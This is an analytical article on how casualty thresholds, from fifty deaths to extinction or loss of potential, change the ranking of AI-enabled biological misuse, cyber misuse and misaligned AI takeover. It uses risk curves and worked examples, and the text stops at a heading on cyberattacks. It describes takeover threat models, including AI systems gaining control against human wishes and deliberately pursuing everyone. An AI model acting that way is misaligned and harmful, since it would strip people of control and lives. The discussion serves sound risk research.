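# Casualty thresholds in definitions of catastrophe and how they change the ranking of AI risks

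## The thresholds in use and what each one counts

A casualty threshold is the number of deaths, or the share of a population killed, that an event must reach to count as a catastrophe. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use thresholds from about fifty deaths up to human extinction. Some use a standard that does not depend on deaths, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The choice affects how probable an AI catastrophe appears and whether the greatest danger appears to be a biological attack aided by AI, a cyberattack, or a takeover by AI systems.

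Two studies illustrate the first effect. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. The experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from "weapons and cyberattacks" alone was 21%. The comparable figures by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The 21% average is at least 60 times as high as any of the tournament figures.

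Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to the definition of catastrophe. Their study set the threshold at more than one million deaths, while the tournament set it at about 800 million, a tenth of humanity. The different death tolls probably account for much of the gap, but the experts in their study could also call an event catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, and the tournament closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

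### From fifty deaths to a billion

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. The table shows each threshold as a share of that number, along with a historical event that passed it, if there is one.

| Threshold | Share of people alive | Past event above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 0.0000006% | London bombings, 2005 (52 victims) |
| Thousands of deaths | 0.00001% per thousand | Attacks of 11 September 2001 (nearly 3,000) |
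| 100,000 deaths | 0.001% | Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 (about 230,000) |
| 1 million deaths | 0.01% | Korean War (more than 2 million) |
| 10 million deaths | 0.1% | First World War (more than 15 million) |
| 10% of humanity | 10%, about 830 million | Probably the Black Death, as a share |
| 1 billion deaths | 12% | None |
| Extinction | 100%, or all but a few thousand people | None |
| Loss of long-term potential | No fixed share | None |

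The lowest threshold is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026. The institute asked its panel for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses nearly the same number of casualties. A threshold this low appeals to forecasters because the question may be resolved within their lifetimes. The panel gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2035.

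Some company safety policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set the threshold at thousands of deaths. This level suits a developer deciding whether to release a product, since one badly misused product might plausibly do harm on that scale. The Forecasting Research Institute chose 100,000 deaths for a 2025 survey about human-caused epidemics. That is far more than any known bioterrorist attack has killed (the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people) and far fewer than COVID-19 killed, so an epidemic that met the threshold would be a new kind of event but would not have to be a pandemic of historic size.

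Two groups use a threshold of one million deaths, for different purposes. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used a million direct deaths within a year to mark possible precursors of existential risk. Saeri and colleagues used a million deaths as the boundary of the top category on a severity scale, which MIT FutureTech has published in full. On that scale, 1 to 99 deaths count as "substantial" harm, 100 to a million as "severe", and more than a million as "catastrophic". The researchers needed one rubric for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, and adapted the best one they could find. An epidemic that kills 1.1 million people and an event that kills all 8.3 billion both count as "catastrophic", so an expert who expects the first gives the same answer as one who expects the second.

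The figure of ten million comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that brought asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI into one field of study. Under their definition, a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify, and one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would. They deliberately left the term vague between those points because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Later writers tightened the definition, and Seth Baum's review of the book in *Risk Analysis* already gave it as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more". A threshold of ten million makes probabilities easier to estimate because history contains many such events. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, the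 Spanish flu and both world wars.

The next threshold is 83 times larger. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, sets it at about a tenth of the world's population. The report also counts events that "have a comparable impact", in wording ScienceAlert quoted at the time. Forecasters then adopted a stricter definition. In the tournament's version, as Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe it, more than 10% of humanity must die within five years. Forecasting work on AI now usually uses "global catastrophe" in this sense. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, but a percentage means the same thing whether the world has two billion people or eight. The threshold is also high enough to exclude every disaster of the past century; the Second World War killed about 3% of the people then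 alive.

A billion deaths is a round-number version of nearly the same threshold, and it is used more in arguments than in surveys. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AI system with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He used the number to show how low his expectations were.

### Extinction and the loss of potential

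The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so that a forecast would not depend on whether a few people survived in a bunker. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the bad event must be *premature* extinction. Greaves also thinks the species does not matter as such, if humans evolve into something else or move to other planets, and settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under this definition, machines that replaced humanity and were themselves intelligent and sentient might not have caused an existential catastrophe. Most people who answer surveys about AI and extinction surely take the word to mean that no humans are left.

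The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the broader concept its standard definition in 2002. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In 2013 he restated the second half as the loss of potential for *desirable* future development, which makes clear that an existential catastrophe can happen even if intelligent life survives. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would be one example. Another would be disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, which may kill many people or none.

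Bostrom and Cirkovic placed global catastrophic and existential risks on one chart, with the scope of a harm on one axis (from a single person to all future generations) and its intensity on the other (from barely noticeable to terminal). Existential risks occupy the extreme corner of the region they call global catastrophic. "Terminal" intensity includes a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, and their examples of possible global catastrophes include worldwide tyranny, so the chart is not simply a scale of deaths with existential catastrophe at its upper end.

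*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the point as arithmetic. Let C be a specified civilization-scale catastrophe, E an existential outcome, and Q the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The first term covers disasters from which humanity never recovers. The second covers routes that involve no such disaster, for instance a gradual and permanent handover of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is a mass-death event with a 10% probability, and that humanity would have a 90% chance of recovering from it. The first term is then 1%. If the chance of disempowerment without mass death is 3%, the total is 4%, and a study that counted only deaths would miss three-quarters of it. An analyst who leaves out the second term is assuming that it is zero.

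### What a count can and cannot do

The main argument for using a death count is that people can check it afterwards. Officials, epidemiologists and demographers already estimate deaths from wars and epidemics. They disagree about the totals, but seldom about whether a disaster killed more than fifty people or more than a million. Researchers can therefore score forecasts and learn which forecasters to trust.

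This advantage shrinks as the threshold rises and disappears at extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for the long run. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* repeats Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can verify apocalyptic predictions by experiment more than once.

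The weakness of a death count is that it leaves out what happens to the survivors. Two pandemics could each kill a fifth of humanity, but the survivors of one might rebuild within a century while the survivors of the other remain at subsistence level forever and never regain advanced civilization. Both pass the 10% threshold by the same margin, although Greaves gives the second kind of case as a standard example of an existential catastrophe. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would not pass the threshold.

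Loss of potential captures this difference, and it is the natural standard for anyone who cares about future generations, but it can be hard to decide whether it has happened. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world and seems very likely to last. An observer soon afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe but could not be certain, because the regime might still fall. One solution is to define the catastrophe as a loss of *expected* value, so that a takeover counts as soon as it makes a good future much less likely. The observer would not have to wait to see whether the regime lasts, but would have to estimate probabilities and rely on a view of what makes a future good, about which people disagree. A forecasting question based on this kind of definition has no obvious resolution date.

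Many definitions also have a damage clause, which lets an event qualify by its financial cost, however few people die. The ratio of the damage threshold to the death threshold varies widely. Bostrom and Cirkovic use $10 trillion in damage or 10 million deaths, a ratio of $1 million per death. The study by Saeri and colleagues uses $100 billion or a million deaths, which is $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute uses $100 billion or 50 deaths, which is $2 billion per death. None of these ratios was meant to price a life, but they show how easily an expensive event with few deaths can qualify. This matters most for cyberattacks, which can cause great financial damage without killing anyone.

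### The three sources of risk

Two of the three sources are forms of misuse, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines as cases where an AI system helps a person cause harm.

Biological misuse is the use of AI to obtain, improve or release a pathogen or toxin. A contagious agent can spread far beyond the place of release, so the death toll could range from a few people to a large part of humanity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found too little evidence to support a numerical limit on the risk.

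Cyber misuse is the use of AI to break into, disable or corrupt computer systems. The deaths it causes are mostly indirect and happen when a hospital, power grid or water supply fails. Attacks are common enough that the same work calibrates its cyber model with public incident records.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes, without needing a human attacker, because their goals differ from the ones their developers intended. This could cause extinction, but it could also disempower people with few deaths, so whether a definition counts deaths or loss of potential matters more here than for either form of misuse.

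Real events may have more than one source. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment and wider systemic risks to make them easier to explain, but predicts that they will mix in future. For example, a misaligned system might spread a pathogen. Any ranking therefore needs an attribution rule to decide which source an event counts under when several contributed to it. A study's categories may also cut across the three sources. Saeri and colleagues group biological weapons and cyberattacks together, so their 21% doesn't show which of the two their experts feared more.

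### Exceedance probability

An exceedance probability is the chance that an event from a given source kills at least a stated number of people by a stated date. Engineers who build flood walls use the same kind of estimate for the chance that a river rises above a given height. In symbols, the probability is P(N ≥ n), where n is the threshold and N is the death toll of the deadliest event from that source by that date.

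In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the same experts gave a much lower probability of AI-related harm when the threshold was higher. For at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave 70%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The comparison is rough because the damage clause raises the first estimate and the second depends on the speed of AI progress.

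When a threshold counts only deaths, raising it can lower the probability of an event that meets it or leave that probability unchanged, but can't increase it, because any event that kills 830 million people also kills at least fifty. Biological misuse, cyber misuse and misaligned takeover may have different probabilities of meeting the lowest threshold, and those probabilities may fall at different rates as the threshold rises.

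## How changing the threshold can reverse a ranking

Plotting a source's exceedance probability against the number of deaths gives a curve that never rises from left to right. Engineers call this a risk curve, or an FN curve when the damage is fatalities. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) builds one from a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. It orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get the chance of at least that much damage at each level. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, part of an engineering textbook, gives an example with two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1%, and another that kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 0.1%. The curve is at 1.1% for 10 deaths, drops to 0.1% just above 10, and reaches zero just above 100.

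A researcher who uses a single casualty threshold compares the heights of the curves at one point.

### Where the curves cross

Let A(n) be the probability that source A kills at least n people by a given date, and B(n) the same probability for source B. A ranks above B at threshold n if A(n) is larger. The ranking can reverse between two thresholds only if the curves cross between them. If A's curve is above B's everywhere, changing the threshold changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

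When one source's curve is higher than another's throughout, economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Princeton's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of lecture notes, proves the main result for gambles over wealth, and it carries over to deaths with the direction reversed. Everyone who measures danger by expected harm, and counts more deaths as more harm, must rank the source with the higher curve first, however much extra weight they put on the largest disasters. If the curves cross, the proof shows how to construct a measure of harm that reverses the order by putting heavy weight on the range of deaths where the second curve is higher and very little elsewhere. A casualty threshold is an extreme measure of this type, with all its weight at one number.

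The curves for two sources can cross more than once. If the sources rank in opposite orders at two thresholds, their curves cross an odd number of times in between. The curves may still cross twice if the order is the same at both thresholds. Beyond the last crossing, the order is fixed. *Consistent Measures of Risk* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2006) points this out for financial losses. If the last crossing lies below a tenth of humanity, the ranking is the same whether the threshold is set at a tenth or at half.

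To see what makes curves cross, it helps to write the probability at a high threshold m as the probability at a lower threshold n times the chance of going on from there:

P(N ≥ m) = P(N ≥ n) × P(N ≥ m, given N ≥ n).

The equation is exact because an event that kills m people has also killed n. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses the same decomposition for extinction, multiplying the chance that a risk causes a catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose risk A is k times as likely as risk B to reach the lower threshold. B overtakes A at the higher threshold if its chance of reaching that threshold, once it has reached the lower one, is more than k times A's.

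### A worked example

This example uses invented probabilities for the period from now to the end of 2050. Biological misuse has a 3% chance of killing at least a million people. If it does, it has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and if it reaches that level, a 1% chance of causing extinction. Misaligned takeover has a 1% chance of killing a million people, but if it does, it has a 60% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and then a 50% chance of causing extinction. The corresponding probabilities for cyber misuse are 0.5%, 2% and almost zero.

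| Threshold | Biological misuse | Misaligned takeover | Cyber misuse | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | Biological, takeover, cyber |
| 10% of humanity | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.01% | Takeover, biological, cyber |
| Extinction | 0.003% | 0.3% | Almost 0 | Takeover, biological, cyber |

Biological misuse is three times as likely as AI takeover to kill at least a million people. But a takeover that kills a million is six times as likely as biological misuse on that scale to go on to kill a tenth of humanity, so takeover is twice as probable at that threshold. At the highest threshold, takeover is a hundred times as probable as biological misuse. Cyber misuse ranks last at all three thresholds.

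The curves for biological misuse and takeover cross somewhere between 1 million and 830 million deaths, but the table doesn't show exactly where. If each curve is a straight line between those points on a chart with logarithmic scales, they cross at about 62 million deaths. Biological misuse would then be ahead at a threshold of 10 million, with 1.4% against 0.8% for takeover, while takeover would be slightly ahead at 100 million.

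The reversal at a tenth of humanity is fairly fragile. If a takeover that had killed a million people had a 30% chance of going on to kill a tenth of humanity, instead of 60%, the two sources would tie at that threshold. Takeover would still be far ahead at extinction, because it is much more likely than the other source to go from killing a tenth of humanity to killing everyone. So people who disagree about the order at a tenth of humanity may be disagreeing about something quite different from people who disagree about the order at extinction.

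A classification by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg suggests why a catastrophe might be much more likely to go on to extinction if AI caused it than if a pandemic did. They class a pandemic as a "vector" risk, one that people carry with them. To cause extinction directly, it would have to get into disaster shelters, submarines and isolated communities. An epidemic also grows in many steps, which gives people repeated chances to respond. A hostile AI system is an "agency" risk, in which an agent deliberately tries to reach everybody and can anticipate the survivors' plans. Human attackers can be an agency risk too, so a group that kept releasing new pathogens until nobody was left would pose a different risk from a typical pandemic. These distinctions are a reason to expect different conditional chances, but they don't establish whether 1% and 50% are the right figures.

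### Definitions that count more than deaths

Now add a damage clause to the lowest threshold, so that an event counts if it kills a million people or costs $100 billion. Kaplan and Garrick note that with two kinds of damage the risk curve becomes a surface, whose height is the probability that both kinds exceed given amounts. A damage clause requires only one of them. If D is the cost of an event and d the damage threshold, then

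P(N ≥ n or D ≥ d) = P(N ≥ n) + P(D ≥ d) − P(N ≥ n and D ≥ d).

Suppose this raises the figure for cyber misuse from 0.5% to 15% and adds nothing to the other two. Cyber misuse moves from last place to first, ahead of biological misuse at 3% and takeover at 1%. The curves for deaths do not change, and nearly all of the 15% comes from events that kill fewer than a million people and may kill nobody. Assuming no increase for the other two risks favours cyber misuse, since an epidemic with 200,000 deaths could easily cost $100 billion as well.

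A low damage threshold can also make the casualty threshold nearly irrelevant. If the researcher raises the casualty threshold to a tenth of humanity but keeps the $100 billion damage threshold, cyber misuse stays at 15%. Biological misuse stays at about 3%, because almost any epidemic that kills a million people would cost more than $100 billion. A reader who noticed only the casualty threshold would expect 0.3% for biological misuse.

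Takeovers that kill few people raise the opposite problem. Suppose there is a further 3% chance that AI systems take lasting control while killing fewer than a million people. The table leaves these events out. If the definition counts either a million deaths or lasting loss of control, takeover rises to 4% and passes biological misuse at 3%.

### Deaths and survivors

Whether the step from a million deaths to a tenth of humanity is larger than the step from there to extinction depends on whether we count deaths or survivors. In deaths, the first step is proportionally far larger, because a tenth of humanity is 830 times a million and extinction is only about ten times a tenth. In survivors, the second step is larger, because about nine-tenths of humanity is still alive after the first and no one is after the second.

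| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 million | 8.3 billion |
| 10% | 830 million | 7.5 billion |
| 90% | 7.5 billion | 830 million |
| 99% | 8.2 billion | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 8.3 billion | 830,000 |
| Extinction, as fewer than 5,000 alive | 8.3 billion | Under 5,000 |

Raising the threshold from a million deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity reduces the number of survivors by about 10%. Raising it again, to the point where fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, divides the number of survivors by almost 1.5 million. On a chart with deaths on the horizontal axis, every outcome from 90% killed to extinction falls within a narrow strip at the right-hand edge.

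Extending a curve of deaths to extinction is risky because the difficulty of reaching the last isolated groups hardly affects the death toll until nearly everyone else is dead, so it could not be detected in data on smaller epidemics. In the worked example, the probability for biological misuse falls by a factor of ten while deaths rise 830-fold. If the curve kept the same slope on logarithmic scales for the remaining tenfold rise in deaths, an epidemic that had killed a tenth of humanity would have a 45% chance of causing extinction, rather than the 1% the example assumes. The extended curve would put the probability of extinction at about 0.14%, some 45 times the example's figure.

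The narrow range between near-extinction and extinction is also where the stakes change most for people who care about future generations. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out that a few survivors might be able to rebuild. On that view, the difference between killing 99.99% of people and killing everyone could matter more than the difference between killing 10% and killing 99%, even though the second difference involves thousands of times as many deaths.

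### Ranking by expected deaths

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the expected number of deaths, which equals the area under the FN curve. In TU Delft's example, each of the two accidents contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, for a total of 0.2.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, favour a method of this kind. They argue that rules based on the position of an FN curve can be inconsistent and lead to unreasonable conclusions, and they would instead minimise the average harm from accidents. Kaplan and Garrick had already rejected the popular formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. They argued that risk is the whole curve, which a single number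 can't convey.

The disagreement grows when an event could kill everyone. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120, provided that society counts N deaths as at least N times as bad as one and doesn't prefer gambles to certainties. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel that had assessed the risk, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But the multiplication is a fair way to show that a tiny probability can still be worth worrying about, although it needs a believable probability for the worst case.

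The worked example has the same weakness. If we count only events that kill at least a million people, and each event kills the minimum for its row in the first table, expected deaths are about 27 million from takeover, 2.7 million from biological misuse and 90,000 from cyber misuse. If each event instead kills nearly enough people to reach the next row, the figures are about 53 million, 47 million and 5 million. The ranges for takeover and biological misuse overlap, so even exact probabilities at three thresholds don't settle which of the two has more expected deaths.

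Extinction accounts for about nine-tenths of the lower figure for takeover, 27 million expected deaths. If the chance that a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to cause extinction were 5% instead of 50%, that figure would fall to about 7 million, but the probabilities at the two lower thresholds would not change. Expected deaths therefore depend most on the chance of going on to extinction, which is also the step with the least evidence.

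Epidemics show that the problem remains even with centuries of data. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The probability of exceeding a given death toll fell so slowly as the toll rose that the fitted curve implied an infinite average. Since no epidemic can kill more people than exist, they transformed the data to cap deaths at the world's population. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

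Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, replied that the result depended on how the curve bends as it approaches the world's population. Corral kept the fitted exponent and the cut-off of 200,000 deaths but bent the curve in several other ways, which gave averages from 2.6 million to 25.7 million. The bend seems to lie beyond the largest epidemic on record, so the data can't show which version is right, and Corral concluded that calculating the average was pointless. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) adds that a curve with a thinner tail could explain the same deaths equally well. There is no comparable record of AI-enabled attacks or takeovers to fit. Expected deaths are best treated as one possible summary of a curve, alongside the probabilities at several thresholds.

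### What a single threshold leaves out

A threshold hides any change that happens entirely on one side of it. Suppose faster vaccine production halves the chance that an epidemic with a million deaths goes on to kill a tenth of humanity. In the example, the probability of killing a tenth of humanity falls from 0.3% to 0.15%, but the probability of at least a million deaths stays at 3%. A government that judged its programmes only by the lower threshold would see no benefit from the vaccines. Better screening of people who order dangerous materials might stop some attacks, which would lower the probability at both thresholds.

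Reporting several points on the curve recovers some of this information. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits on acceptable risk, which combine a probability with a severity of harm. They note that such a limit can consist of one pair of values or of several. Engineers sometimes draw a line across the whole FN chart. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives its formula as

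P(N ≥ n) ≤ C / n^α,

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. With α = 1, ten times as many deaths must be at least ten times less likely. With α = 2 they must be a hundred times less likely, which reflects a special aversion to large disasters.

If a regulator used the first rule and, implausibly, accepted a 3% chance of a million deaths, all three sources would pass. A regulator who checked only that threshold would therefore approve them all. At a threshold of a tenth of humanity, the limit would be about 0.0036% and all three would fail. The risk from biological misuse is 83 times that limit, the risk from takeover about 166 times and the risk from cyber misuse almost three times.

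### How the time horizon can act like a threshold

An exceedance probability also needs an end date, and moving that date can change the ranking even if the casualty threshold stays the same. Suppose that the 0.3% chance of biological misuse killing a tenth of humanity builds up evenly from now to the end of 2050. Suppose also that takeover on that scale is impossible until the end of 2030, and that its 0.6% chance builds up evenly over the following twenty years. These dates, like the probabilities, are invented. A forecast to the end of 2030 gives biological misuse 0.05% and takeover zero. The two risks are equal if the forecast ends late in 2033, and takeover ranks higher if it ends later.

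A forecast with a short horizon leaves out a source of risk that develops late, much as a low threshold can rank a less frequent but deadlier source second. The effect of the horizon also depends on the threshold. If takeover risk follows the same schedule at a threshold of a million deaths, biological misuse ranks first in every year up to 2050. Extending the forecast from 2030 to 2050 therefore doesn't change the order at that threshold, although it reverses the order at another.

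The effect is visible in the design of actual risk models. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out a way to estimate results such as the probability that AI-assisted cyberattacks do more than a given amount of damage in a year. They acknowledge that their scenarios lean towards familiar kinds of attack, but think this may be justified over the next twelve months, when entirely new kinds probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That reasoning is sensible for a one-year estimate but would not support a ranking for 2050. They also expect their method to underestimate the total when rare, very large losses matter, and recommend modelling those separately.

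Longer forecasts need models in which attackers and defenders change. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 experts that most current models describe a likely attack against a fixed set of defences. Modellers can add both sides' responses, but each addition means more quantities to estimate. The paper also describes the alternative of keeping the models simple and replacing them often.

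## Scenario studies of how many people each risk could kill

The worked example used invented probabilities. Researchers can estimate real ones by asking forecasters, or by reasoning from past disasters and the physical steps by which an event would kill people. The second method works best for epidemics, because there are centuries of recorded death tolls. Cyberattacks have a long record of financial losses but very few known deaths. A misaligned takeover has never happened, so estimates of its death toll rest on argument alone.

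### Death tolls of past pandemics

The death tolls below come from Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023). The shares use rough figures for the world's population at the time.

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of people then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1346–1353 | 50 million | About 12% |
| Population collapse in the Americas, 1492–1600 | 48 million | About 10% |
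| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 50–100 million | 3–6% |
| HIV/AIDS, 1981–2022 | 33 million | Under 1% |
| COVID-19, to November 2023 | 27 million | 0.3% |

All five passed Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of ten million deaths. Only the Black Death killed a tenth of humanity quickly, and it took about six years, so it might not meet a definition that requires the deaths to occur within five years. The collapse in the Americas lasted a century, and war, conquest and slavery contributed to it along with disease.

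The older totals are very uncertain. Historians estimate the Black Death's toll from tax, rent and parish records that survive for parts of Europe, and nobody has a comprehensive figure for the rest of the world. Cirillo and Taleb used a list of epidemics that puts the Black Death's total at about 140 million, nearly three times the estimate for Europe.

The chance that an epidemic with a million deaths goes on to kill a tenth of humanity matters most for ranking risks. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) fitted two curves to Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics. Under the first, a power law, each tenfold rise in the death toll divides the probability by the same factor. Under the second, a log-normal curve, that factor grows as the toll rises, so the very largest epidemics are rarer. Corral's fitted values imply a chance of about 10% under the power law and 1.4%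 under the log-normal curve. When fitted only to epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which leaves out both the Black Death and COVID-19, the curves imply 11% and 0.6%.

Cirillo and Taleb concluded from the same epidemics that pandemics pose a "potentially existential risk for humanity". But when Corral simulated epidemics from the log-normal curve, they looked just like the historical ones, so we can't tell from the record which curve is right. The record also has large gaps, with only one epidemic listed between 735 and 1485.

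The worked example used 10% for this step. At 1.4%, the chance of biological misuse killing a tenth of humanity would be 0.04% instead of 0.3%, and takeover would be about fourteen times as likely as misuse to kill that many people, instead of twice as likely. However, both curves describe natural epidemics, and a deliberate attack could follow a different curve.

### A power law for biological attacks

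The record of biological attacks is much thinner. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolated from it as one of three rough ways to estimate the risk that bioweapons cause human extinction. Earlier research had found that terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than n people is then

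P(N > n) = n^(−0.5),

so an attack with ten times as many deaths is about three times less likely. For 5 billion deaths the formula gives 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, roughly the rate of recorded incidents. They also assumed that one in ten attacks with more than 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down. The result is a 1.4 in a million chance of extinction each year.

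With the same assumptions, the formula gives a curve for any period. Over 25 years it looks like this:

| Threshold | Probability over 25 years |
|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 2.5% |
| 10% of humanity | 0.09% |
| 5 billion deaths | 0.035% |
| Extinction | 0.0035% |

The first and last figures happen to be close to the worked example's 3% and 0.003%. The figure for a tenth of humanity is lower than the example's because, under the power law, an attack that has killed a million people has only a 3.5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity.

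The formula doesn't fit the record of biological attacks well, even at low death tolls. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The formula implies that about 13 of the 42 should have killed at least ten people, but only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five. If a fatal attack happens once in forty years instead of every year, all four probabilities fall by a factor of about forty.

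The exponent is doubtful too. It comes partly from chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person. It also seems to mix injuries with deaths. The example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties was by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose nerve gas injured thousands of people in Tokyo but killed about a dozen. A small change in the exponent matters most at the highest thresholds. With an exponent of 0.6, the probability of a million deaths would be a quarter as high, and the probability of 5 billion deaths would be a ninth as high.

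The estimate may also be too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it conservative because past attackers did not have the biotechnology that future ones will have, and they think the true risk could differ from it by many orders of magnitude. Their similar calculation for wars, with an exponent of 0.41 and a tenth of the worst wars attributed to bioweapons, gives a yearly extinction risk of 5 in 10 million. Another of their methods, based on laboratory research with dangerous viruses, gives between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million. It assumes that one pandemic in 10,000 from such research would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

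### Why an epidemic might not kill everyone

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach isolated communities, infect people with rare genetic resistance, and spread despite quarantines and treatments. Evolution may also make extinction less likely, because a pathogen that becomes deadlier often spreads less easily.

These obstacles matter at different thresholds. Protective measures and the trade-off between deadliness and spread could end an epidemic long before it killed a tenth of humanity. Remoteness and genetic resistance protect only a small minority, so they matter mainly when the threshold is extinction.

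Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give evidence that the obstacles can fail. Among Native American peoples, European diseases killed 86% of the Massachusett, 95% of the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% of the Western Abenaki. Losses this severe were most common where several diseases arrived together among people who had no immunity. Disease has also wiped out some animal species, mostly amphibians but also a species of rat on Christmas Island.

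Engineering could weaken the obstacles further. Natural selection produces the trade-off between deadliness and spread, and a person who designs a pathogen may be able to avoid it. No known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, transmission, reach and resistance to treatment, but each of these traits exists in some disease. Resistance to one pathogen may also offer little protection against several.

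The historical cases are better evidence for enormous death tolls than for extinction. Even the Western Abenaki had survivors, and the rat lived on a single island. If 2% of humanity survived a pandemic today, about 166 million people would be left.

### The laboratory trial with novices

An attacker has to produce a pathogen before facing any of these obstacles. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%),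 compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

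This evidence concerns how many people could begin an attack. Suppose AI made successful attackers 1.4 times as common and changed nothing else. The probability would be about 1.4 times as high at every threshold, but an attack that had killed a million people would be no more likely than before to kill a tenth of humanity. The trial did not measure how deadly a pathogen might be or how much AI could help an expert make one deadlier, which matter most for the probability of the highest death tolls.

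Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But AI companies have released much more capable models since the trial, and people have had more practice using them.

### Cyberattacks: large losses and few known deaths

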